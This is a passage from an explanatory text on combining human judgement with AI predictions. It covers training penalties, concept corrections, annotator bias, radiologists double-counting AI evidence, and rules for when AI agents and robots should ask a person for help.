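Readable models still depend on someone reading them carefully. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor could review in an afternoon. A model of hospital readmissions in the same paper had more than 4,000, and the researchers examined only the most influential terms for three patients. People are also more likely to question a surprising pattern than a plausible one, even though either could be true or false. In the pneumonia data, the risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might reflect retirement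 and its effects on insurance and access to care, but they were less sure the second was real. A reviewer who smoothed out both might have removed a real effect.

### Penalise or remove irrelevant features

Nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from a set of graphs, but people can often tell which parts of an input should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this knowledge into a training penalty. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise its prediction error. They added a second term to the quantity that the model minimises:

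λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × gₙ_d)²

Here Aₙ_d is 1 if a person has marked part d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙ_d measures how much the model's output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. Ross and colleagues calculated it from the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, summed over the possible answers. The model is therefore penalized for being sensitive to anything that people have marked, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

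They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. In the training images, they put a small grey square in one corner whose shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network learned to use the square and got only 55 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on images without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network recovered its normal accuracy.

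People may not need to mark many examples. On another artificial task, marks on 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the dataset, were enough to make the model switch to a different rule, provided every round of training included some of them. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deletion because human marks can be imprecise and something irrelevant in one example may matter in another.

Those tests were easy for the people involved because the researchers had planted the false clues themselves. In real images, it is hard to mark individual pixels as irrelevant. The gradient can also be close to zero when a model is very confident, even if it relies on a false clue.

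When nobody knows which clues are false, Ross and colleagues propose training one model, then training another that is penalised for relying on what the first relied on most, and repeating this until an expert has several models to choose from. In the digit test, the second model recovered normal accuracy without any human marks. But by the last round some models were using the grey squares again, so the expert's choice still mattered.

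In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) applied human judgement to features inside a language model. They used sparse autoencoders to separate the model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, or features, which a person can try to interpret by reading passages in which they are active. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then examined the features that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Afterwards the classifier depended much less on gender and identified professions more accurately when gender and profession were no longer linked.

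This method doesn't require a list of false clues in advance, but people must interpret each feature correctly. A feature that responds to the word "she" might also respond to descriptions of patient care, and switching it off would remove both. Reviewers should therefore test each removal, for example by comparing the classifier's errors on male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

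### Correct a concept in a single case

People can also correct a feature in one case without retraining the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that first estimate concepts chosen by people, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur, and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. If a doctor corrects one of the estimates, the network updates its prediction using the new value.

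Suppose that a chest X-ray model estimates the log-odds of a disease as

log-odds = −2 + 3c,

where c is the probability that the model assigns to fluid in the chest. With c = 0.9, the log-odds are 0.7 and the risk is 67 per cent. A clinician looks at the image and sees that the "fluid" is actually a tube. She sets c to 0, the log-odds become −2, and the risk falls to 12 per cent. She doesn't have to estimate the risk herself, and a colleague can later check exactly what she changed.

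The same property makes a mistaken correction dangerous. If there was fluid after all, c should have been 1 and the risk 73 per cent, but the clinician's change would still lower the estimate to 12 per cent. In this example the model has no other information that could contradict her.

Koh and colleagues tested the approach on 36,369 knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray models used ten concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The better versions had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Replacing two estimated concepts with their true values reduced the error to about 0.3. With the birds, the best bottleneck model was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network before any correction, and its accuracy didn't improve much until several groups of concepts were corrected.

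However, a computer, not a doctor, made the corrections in these experiments, using the recorded values. The researchers acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes. In one X-ray model, trained mainly to get the grade right with little weight on the concepts, replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones even increased the error slightly. The model's internal values were named after the concepts but did not match them closely.

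Later work shows that this problem persists. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests designs that limit "leakage", in which a concept value carries information beyond the concept itself. For example, if the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 for "fluid" also reflects the patient's age, correcting the value to 1 or 0 erases useful information along with the error. The proposed models improved steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. Models that allow only yes-or-no concepts leak less and eventually reached high accuracy, but they started well behind and improved slowly over the first few corrections. A busy clinician may make only one or two corrections, so these models could be less accurate in a hospital than their results with every concept corrected suggest. This study also simulated the corrections using the true values.

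*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports larger gains from smaller changes. Its models classify an image from a written caption. The researchers took the 20 classes with the most mistakes in each dataset and added one characteristic of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points; in a dataset of flowers, for example, it rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the caption controls the prediction, but weak evidence that people could make the same improvement in practice, because choosing the characteristic required knowing the correct class, and a person who already knew the class would not need the model.

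There is also no principled method for making corrections, as *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. Before relying on corrections, a designer should ask the people who will make them to correct a sample of cases without seeing the outcomes, then compare the predictions before and after.

The list of concepts may also be incomplete. Developers can let some information bypass the concepts and go directly from the image to the prediction, which may improve accuracy. But in the chest X-ray example, the tube could then raise the predicted risk through the direct route even after the clinician had set the fluid to zero. Koh and colleagues had no complete solution to this problem.

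### Choose correctors and keep their disagreements

All these repairs depend on human judgement, which may be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including how much pain those patients can tolerate. If such doctors labelled pain for a concept model, the model would learn their error and repeat it in every later prediction. Developers would then have replaced a bias in the data with the bias of the people who label it. Final reviewers may also treat groups unequally, but their decisions affect only the cases they review.

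An uncorrected model also contains human judgements. Someone chose cost as the target, and someone decided to record a normal heart rate as zero. Other people can at least examine an explicit correction. The danger is that a small group makes the correction without showing anyone else the reasons.

The people consulted should depend on the fault being corrected. Nurses who run a care programme know what it is meant to achieve, and patients may know why some of their neighbours never use it. Doctors can explain the asthma pattern, but they may know little about missed appointments or the cost of transport. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that developers should work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, because those people are best placed to advise on hard ethical questions and historical context. They also propose a rotating panel from several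 disciplines. Affected people, hospitals and insurers all have their own interests, so rotation may help to stop any one group from controlling the corrections. The panel should also be free to reject the whole project, since a more accurate model may leave ethical problems unsolved. Kusner and Loftus doubt, for example, that a more accurate model for predicting crime would solve many of the ethical problems in policing.

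Designers can also test the people who correct the data for bias. Kusner and Loftus describe an experiment in which health professionals receive two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. Designers could mix such pairs in with the ordinary cases that annotators label, so that the annotators don't notice the test. Different labels for the two profiles would reveal a bias, but identical labels would be less conclusive, because a name is only a small part of how ethnicity affects a person's treatment.

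When annotators disagree, developers often keep only the majority's answer. Koh and colleagues did this with their bird data. If most of the labels for crows described black wings, they recorded every crow as having black wings. This is a sensible way to remove careless errors from bird labels, but when annotators are labelling pain or offensive language, the minority may be the people who understand the case best.

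It is better to store each annotator's answer, with a reason and some information about their expertise, so that developers can use the disagreement in training. Ross and colleagues suggest weighted marks as an extension of their method. If seven out of ten annotators consider part of an image irrelevant, the mark, A, could be 0.7 instead of 1. Because the formula squares A, the penalty would be 49 per cent of its full strength, so a developer who wanted 70 per cent would have to set A at about 0.84. Weights can't replace the reasons, though. If the three dissenters are the only ones who have worked with the type of scanner that took the image, the developer should ask them what they noticed before averaging the answers.

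### Check the repair on new data and across groups

A corrected model can look worse than the original if developers test it on the old data. In the pneumonia records, asthmatic patients received intensive care and mostly survived. A model with a corrected asthma term would overestimate their risk in those records, so its measured accuracy would probably fall. If so, a developer who kept the higher-scoring version would restore the error. To judge the correction, a hospital needs evidence from patients who received different care, or a trial in which doctors see the model's predictions but continue to admit asthmatic patients as before.

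Image models need test data in which the false clue no longer predicts the right answer. Ross and colleagues could measure their repair only because they randomised the grey squares in the test images. Koh and colleagues trained models on images with each bird species pasted onto a particular kind of background, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the best bottleneck models misidentified 48 per cent. The researchers do not expect the bottleneck to help with every set of concepts or every change in the data.

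Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a small group. For example, a repair might be tested on 900 patients from one group and 100 from another. If errors fall from 90 to 63 in the larger group and rise from 10 to 20 in the smaller, the total falls from 100 to 83 and the repair looks successful, even though the smaller group's error rate has doubled. Developers should report results for each group separately and test enough cases in each to detect a change of this size.

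They also need to choose what to compare. The health algorithm would have passed a comparison of predicted and actual costs in each racial group. It failed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients from different racial groups who had equal scores. They used laboratory results such as blood sugar as well as the number of diagnoses, so differences in diagnosis were less likely to explain the gap in health. A hospital that adopts a new target should repeat this comparison with a measure of health that the target does not include.

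## Combine a person's situational information with a prediction

Even a model with the right target and sound features will lack some facts about the case at hand. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 100 crates of drinks next week. The manager knows that a festival will add 30 crates, but the model has no data on the festival. She estimates that the shop would sell 80 crates in a normal week, so she forecasts 110. She then sees the model's forecast and has to choose a final number.

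If the model is right about a normal week and the manager is right about the festival, the best forecast is 130. Both of their forecasts are too low, because the model leaves out the festival and the manager underestimates normal sales. Many people would split the difference and order 105, but no weighted average of 100 and 110 can reach 130.

Let M be the model's forecast, N the manager's figure for a normal week and P her estimate of the festival's effect. Her own forecast is N + P. If she gives it a weight of w and gives the model's forecast the remaining 1 − w, the result is

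M + wP + w(N − M).

With w at one half, she keeps only half of the festival's effect (15 crates) and brings in half of her error about a normal week (minus 10). A larger weight would keep more of the festival, but also more of the error. The same habit does a different kind of damage in a week without a festival:

| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 |
| Manager alone | 110 | 80 |
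| Average of the two | 105 | 90 |
| Model plus private information | 130 | 100 |

The manager relies too much on the model in the festival week and too little in the ordinary week. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something useful. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after being shown an algorithm's predictions. They showed this bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

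In a second experiment, the researchers cut error by 25 per cent by showing people which features the algorithm used. This helped even if people didn't know how the algorithm used them. The manager also needs to know what her model takes into account. If the festival takes place every June and the model has learned from past Junes, its forecast may already include the extra crates, in which case she would be wrong to add them again. A third experiment cut error by 34 per cent by trying to steer people away from averaging altogether, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information.

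Averaging can help when two forecasters use much the same facts but make different random errors, because some of the errors cancel out. It fails in the festival week because a single weight has to cover both the manager's knowledge of the festival, which deserves full weight, and her view of a normal week, which deserves almost none.

### Ask for an adjustment instead of a forecast

A company can also change the question it asks the manager. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, studied systems in which an algorithm produces the final forecast using a person's judgement as one of its inputs. A company would usually ask the manager for a direct forecast, and the manager would answer 110. The researchers propose asking instead for a "private information adjustment", the amount by which the algorithm should change its forecast to account for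 information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. The manager would answer plus 30.

Asking a manager only for her adjustment has no advantage if she is perfectly consistent. If she always puts a normal week 20 crates below the model's figure, an algorithm can learn from her past forecasts to correct for the error. It would work out from her forecast of 110 crates that she expects the festival to add 30. But a real manager might read the same sales figures and put a normal week at 80 on Monday and at 95 on Thursday. The algorithm then can't tell whether she expects the festival to add 30 crates or 15. If the company asks only for the adjustment, she doesn't have to estimate a normal week.

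Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage of the adjustment question grows with the random error people make in using public information, meaning the data that the algorithm also has. It shrinks as people make more random error in judging their private information. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that local events typically shift sales by 20 crates in either direction, that the model is otherwise exact, and that the algorithm has learned from past cases how much weight to give the manager's answer. All the figures below are standard deviations, in crates:

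| Manager's random error about a normal week | Manager's random error about the event | Final error if she gives a full forecast | Final error if she gives an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| 15 | 30 | 17.2 | 16.6 |

Without the manager's answer, the error would be 20. Her answer reduces the error in every row, but the form of the question matters a lot only in the second row, where she is erratic about ordinary sales and fairly good at judging events.

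The calculation also shows that the answer of 130 should be lower, because it includes the manager's full adjustment of plus 30. If her error about events is 10 crates, the algorithm should apply only 80 per cent of the adjustment, or plus 24. If her error is 30 crates, it should apply about 31 per cent, or plus 9. Estimating these shares requires a record of her past adjustments and what happened afterwards. No such record exists for a new kind of event, so someone has to decide how far to trust her.

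Controlled experiments with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported the predictions of Ibrahim and colleagues. Experienced managers may be more consistent about ordinary sales than these participants, and would then gain less from the new question.

People can answer the question correctly only if they know what information the algorithm already uses, so the form should list it. For example, it could read, "The forecast is 100 crates. It uses past sales, prices and the weather. By how much should it change because of something not on this list, and what is the reason?" The form should make it easy to answer zero, because zero is correct in most weeks. An analyst can later use the reasons to see which facts come up often enough to record as data.

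A general reminder that the model lacks some facts seems to help less. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with prompts about facts that might affect the outcome but were unavailable to the model. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's output, and their effect varied with what people already knew about the subject, but they did not reliably make the predictions more accurate. One possible reason is that a prompt can draw the manager's attention to the festival without telling her which number to adjust, so she may still start from her own figure of 80.

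### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Separating a person's information from the prediction is harder with medical images than with a festival's effect on sales, because the doctor and the AI look at the same image and the doctor may also know things about the patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals.

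The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists normally also receive a clinical history, which here consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. They can use the history to distinguish between conditions that look alike on an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

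All the radiologists saw the X-rays, but the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. For each medical condition, the radiologists used a slider to estimate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

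The researchers used three versions of the experiment because each had a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists judged 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This avoided memory effects, but the researchers could not compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

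Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience. They gave a probability for every condition in every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if their average was above 50 per cent. Medical records would have been a poor alternative, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and the selective labels problem affects the tests that do exist.

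The clinical history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the expert standard by 4.0 per cent. This is a small improvement, since the average distance across the whole experiment was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4 per cent of that is less than 0.01.

The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Most of the radiologists would have agreed with the experts more often if they had copied its predictions. The AI did not help more when the radiologists also had the patient's history, and they took about 4 per cent longer when they used it.

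When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3 per cent. On average, the gains and losses in their performance roughly cancelled out. They did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

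Distrust or lack of effort can't easily explain these results. In a final survey, only 16 per cent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

A more serious limitation is that the five experts who set the standard saw the clinical history, so participants who also saw it may have agreed with them more partly because they were reading the same notes. The AI had no access to the notes, which put it at a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including one based on the other participants' judgements and one limited to cases where the experts clearly leaned one way, and found the same pattern. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on borderline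 cases or on these five experts, but they can't rule out errors that radiologists in general share.

### Underweighting and double counting

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. It is easiest to express the rule in odds, because each new piece of evidence multiplies them by some factor. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers described a radiologist's final judgement as

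log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds).

The radiologist's own odds come from their judgement without the AI. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change those odds. An ideal reasoner gives both terms a weight of 1, and counts as the AI's evidence only what it adds to the radiologist's own knowledge.

The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave far less weight to the AI than to their own judgement, the opposite of automation bias. But underweighting alone could not have made anyone worse off, because a radiologist who adjusts her judgement too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer than if she had not adjusted it. Since the AI did make some judgements worse, the radiologists must also have made a second error.

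The second error was double counting. The researchers compared three accounts of the radiologists' behaviour. In the one that fit best, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent probability of having a condition, which is odds of 1 to 1. A radiologist then notices a shadow on the image that multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 80 per cent. If neither has any other evidence, the AI's report adds nothing and the probability is still 80 per cent. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and wrongly reports 94 per cent.

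If the AI had instead relied on a separate sign of equal strength that she had missed, 94 per cent would be correct. The estimated weights produce the same answer in both situations:

| What the AI relied on | Right probability | Full weight, treated as independent | With the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 80% | 94% | 83% |
| A separate sign | 94% | 94% | 83% |

The radiologist makes much the same mistake as the shop manager. She gives the AI's prediction the same weight whether or not it draws on evidence she lacks, so she adjusts her estimate too much when they share the evidence and too little when they don't. Underweighting the AI limits the error when the evidence is shared. Training that only persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more would improve their estimates when the signs are separate, but could push their estimates towards 94 per cent when the signs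 are shared.

Double counting can also move a judgement in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 40 per cent chance, which is evidence of disease compared with the average patient. The radiologist, who has studied the same image, already puts the chance at 50 per cent. If 45 per cent of past patients with this combination of judgements had the condition, the AI's prediction should lower her estimate slightly. But if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to 56 per cent with the estimated weights. In the real data, too, when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones.

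The researchers then sorted the radiologists' judgements by what double counting should do to them, and checked what had happened in the experiment. Negative numbers mean that the AI brought radiologists closer to the expert standard:

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of judgements | Observed change in error with the AI | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
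| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes add up to almost zero when weighted by their shares, which is how an accurate AI could influence so many judgements without improving the average.

This is good evidence for double counting, because the harm appeared in the group of judgements where the theory predicts it. It is less direct than the evidence on averages, since the researchers had to estimate statistically how much the AI and each radiologist overlapped, and had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The weights also describe the group as a whole, and about 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view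 of their own accuracy gained more.

### When it is better to withhold the AI's advice

If people count shared evidence twice, the benefit of showing them a prediction depends on how much of the evidence they share with the AI. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically by splitting the effect of the AI's advice into two parts. The first is the marginal value of its information, which is its information gain (as Guo and colleagues define it) over what the person already knows. The second is a penalty for the mistakes people make when they combine the advice with their own knowledge. The advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

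An AI's marginal value can be very different from its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease and treatment is worthwhile above 50 per cent. The doctor has evidence that multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability to only about 5 per cent. The AI has separate evidence of the same strength. Neither piece of evidence would justify treatment alone, but together they raise the probability to 71 per cent. If the AI had only the same evidence as the doctor, its marginal value would be zero.

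The measure of overlap in this model is the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. A doctor and an AI both estimate a patient's usual blood pressure by averaging readings, each with a random error of 10 units. The doctor has 12 readings. Three quarters of the AI's readings are also among the doctor's, but she doesn't know this, so she combines the two averages as if every reading were separate. The table gives the average squared error of each estimate, so lower numbers are better:

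| AI's readings | Of these, shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with the AI | Each reading counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 12 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

When the AI has four readings, one is new to the doctor, but counting the other three twice hurts more than the new one helps, so she would do better without the AI. With eight readings, the AI has two new ones, and the doctor and AI together do better than either alone. With 16, the AI has all the doctor's readings and four more, so its own estimate is the best available and the doctor's input makes it worse.

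Amin and colleagues find the same sequence when overlap is intermediate, where it is best to withhold a weak AI's advice, show a better one's, and let a very good one decide. When overlap is low, even people who combine evidence badly benefit from the advice, until the AI is good enough to decide alone. When overlap is high, the advice is never worth showing, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

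These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. The person in the model treats the AI's information as entirely independent of their own, however often the two agree, and never learns. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving while people's use of it does not. Training people to use AI is therefore a way to postpone that point. The conclusion also assumes that the AI has access to enough of the relevant evidence, which it doesn't if nobody has recorded the deciding fact.

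In the model, overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it keeps using the same sources. Connecting it to a new source can change the overlap suddenly. If the drinks company adds a calendar of local events to its model, the forecast for the festival week rises to 130. A manager who doesn't know about the change will add her usual 30 and order 160. A company that gives a model more data therefore has to tell the people who adjust its forecasts, and update the list of features on the form the same day.

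### Keep the person's evidence separate

The adjustment question could also help with diagnosis when the private information is a distinct fact. Suppose the AI gives a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia from the X-ray alone, and the radiologist judges that the patient's cough and fever double the odds. The combined estimate is 46 per cent, and it counts the shadow on the image only once. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this question, and doctors may find it hard to think in odds. The question also cannot capture a radiologist's skill at reading the image differently from the AI, because she would have to know which details the AI had missed.

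A hospital can instead record the radiologist's full judgement before she sees the AI's prediction, then combine the two with a formula fitted to past cases. Nobody has to identify the shared evidence. If radiologists and the AI usually made the same mistakes in those cases, the formula will give their agreement less weight. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a benchmark of this kind from the judgements of radiologists who had the clinical history. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and was more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

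The benchmark shows that the radiologists' judgements contained useful information the AI lacked, but a working system might achieve less. Radiologists who know a formula will adjust their answers may start to exaggerate them, a possibility the researchers left for future work. The formula would also need refitting whenever the AI changed. And the hospital would still pay for a radiologist's time on every case, including those where the AI is confident and usually right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, if radiologists use predictions as they did in this experiment, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

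## Decide when the AI should ask a person

Having a shop manager fill in an adjustment form every week takes up her time even when she has nothing to add. An AI system that could recognise when it lacked context would ask only when it needed her input. This ability is especially useful in language-model agents because they take on open-ended tasks.

Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to add an export button to a company's sales page. The request is ambiguous because the button could export the rows on the screen or the whole sales table. The agent also doesn't know which file format the accountant's software accepts. And someone has to weigh convenience against privacy to decide whether the file should include customers' names.

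The agent's reason for asking affects where it should look first. Only the user knows what she meant, although the surrounding code may make one reading more likely. The file format may be in a manual or visible in last month's files, so the agent should check those before it interrupts anyone. If the company has no policy on customers' names, searching won't settle whether to include them, and the user should decide. She is much more likely to be mistaken about the file format than about what she meant.

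### What a question is worth

An agent should ask a question when the expected loss that the answer would prevent is greater than the burden of asking. Suppose the agent sees a 70 per cent chance that the user means the rows on the screen and a 30 per cent chance that she means the whole table. A wrong guess would waste 60 minutes of her time, and a question would take 5. Acting on the more likely reading has an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the probabilities were 95 and 5 per cent, the expected loss would be only 3 minutes, so the agent should proceed and state its assumption, which lets the user correct a wrong guess early. With these times, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 5/60, or about 8.3 per cent.

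More generally,

value of a question = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the answer.

The value of a question is the information gain from the earlier tests of human expertise, measured as loss avoided. If the company's whole sales table fits on one screen, both readings produce the same file, so the question has no value even when the agent considers them equally likely. But a 5 per cent chance of ruining a day's work (480 minutes) has an expected loss of 24 minutes, which justifies a question.

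The rule assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so that readings it assigns a 95 per cent probability are right about 95 per cent of the time. If those readings are right only 70 per cent of the time, the agent will save the user 5 minutes by not asking but lose them 18 minutes on average.

The rule also depends on getting a useful answer. If the user's answers are wrong one time in ten, asking has an expected loss of 11 minutes (6 from wrong answers and 5 for the question), compared with 18 if the agent acts on its first guess. If they are wrong more than about 22 per cent of the time, the agent should go with its first guess. And if the user replies that she doesn't know, the question has taken 5 minutes without helping the agent decide.

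Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind with language-model agents on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule consistently matched or beat the best alternatives that the researchers had tuned by hand for each task. Someone still has to assign a number to the user's effort, and that number will be higher for a surgeon during an operation than for a programmer at her desk.

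### Ask when more than one action is plausible

Developers can use past cases to compensate for badly calibrated probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of plausible answers with a controlled error rate. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system works as follows:

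1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the system records the probability it gives to each one. Comparing single letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a longer sentence tends to have a lower probability.
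3. Before using the robot, the researchers label the correct action in 400 example scenarios and note the probability that the model gave it.
4. They use these 400 probabilities to set a threshold that the correct action usually reaches.
5. In a new scenario, the system keeps every action that reaches the threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

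For N examples and an acceptable failure rate of ε, the basic method ranks the recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and a target success rate of 85 per cent, the threshold is the 341st probability. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. If there is only one bowl and the model gives it 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

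The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues set a slightly more cautious threshold so that they could be 99 per cent sure of meeting the target with their particular 400 examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

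The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's confidence being accurate. With a worse model, the system asks for help more often instead of making more mistakes. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, but the system using it still chose correct plans 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent. It needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for a better model.

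However, the guarantee covers only the choice of action, and it holds only on average across scenarios like the examples. In a test with a physical robot in an office kitchen, 87 per cent of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it could choose the right action and still fail to carry it out. The guarantee also no longer holds if the text description omits an object that matters, or if the person gives the wrong help. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen would have no guarantee in a hospital, where people may use different objects and give different instructions.

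The method also doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. If the model gave the metal bowl 0.85 and the plastic bowl 0.1, the robot would microwave the metal bowl without asking. The expected-loss rule would favour asking, because even a small chance of a fire matters more than a few seconds of someone's time. A designer could use both rules, or require approval before any dangerous action.

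A guarantee can also require a lot of help. In another test, a robot sorted food according to a person's preferences but knew only some of them. To reach a success rate of about 75 per cent, it had to ask in 92 per cent of trials.

### Models that guess instead of asking

Chatbots and coding agents often have no such threshold, and many of them guess. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well language models perform when they receive facts gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic and split each into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, given how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user, opening with the general question and revealing at most one more piece per turn.

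The 15 models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Rewording does not explain the drop, because models that received the same pieces in a single list kept about 95 per cent of their original score. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped by about as much as far smaller models.

Laban and Hayashi found that the models often filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control when the models answered, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of this gap.

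A correction doesn't fully undo an early guess. When the simulated user repeated everything it had said at every turn, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to only 65.3, far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. Designers estimating the harm from a wrong guess should therefore include the errors that remain after the user supplies the missing fact. Starting a new conversation with all the facts in one message may work better than continuing the old one.

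In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause of this drop in performance. They argue that the models can do the task but fail to grasp what users want, and they report a method that significantly reduces the drop. Both explanations are reasons to establish what the user wants before starting work.

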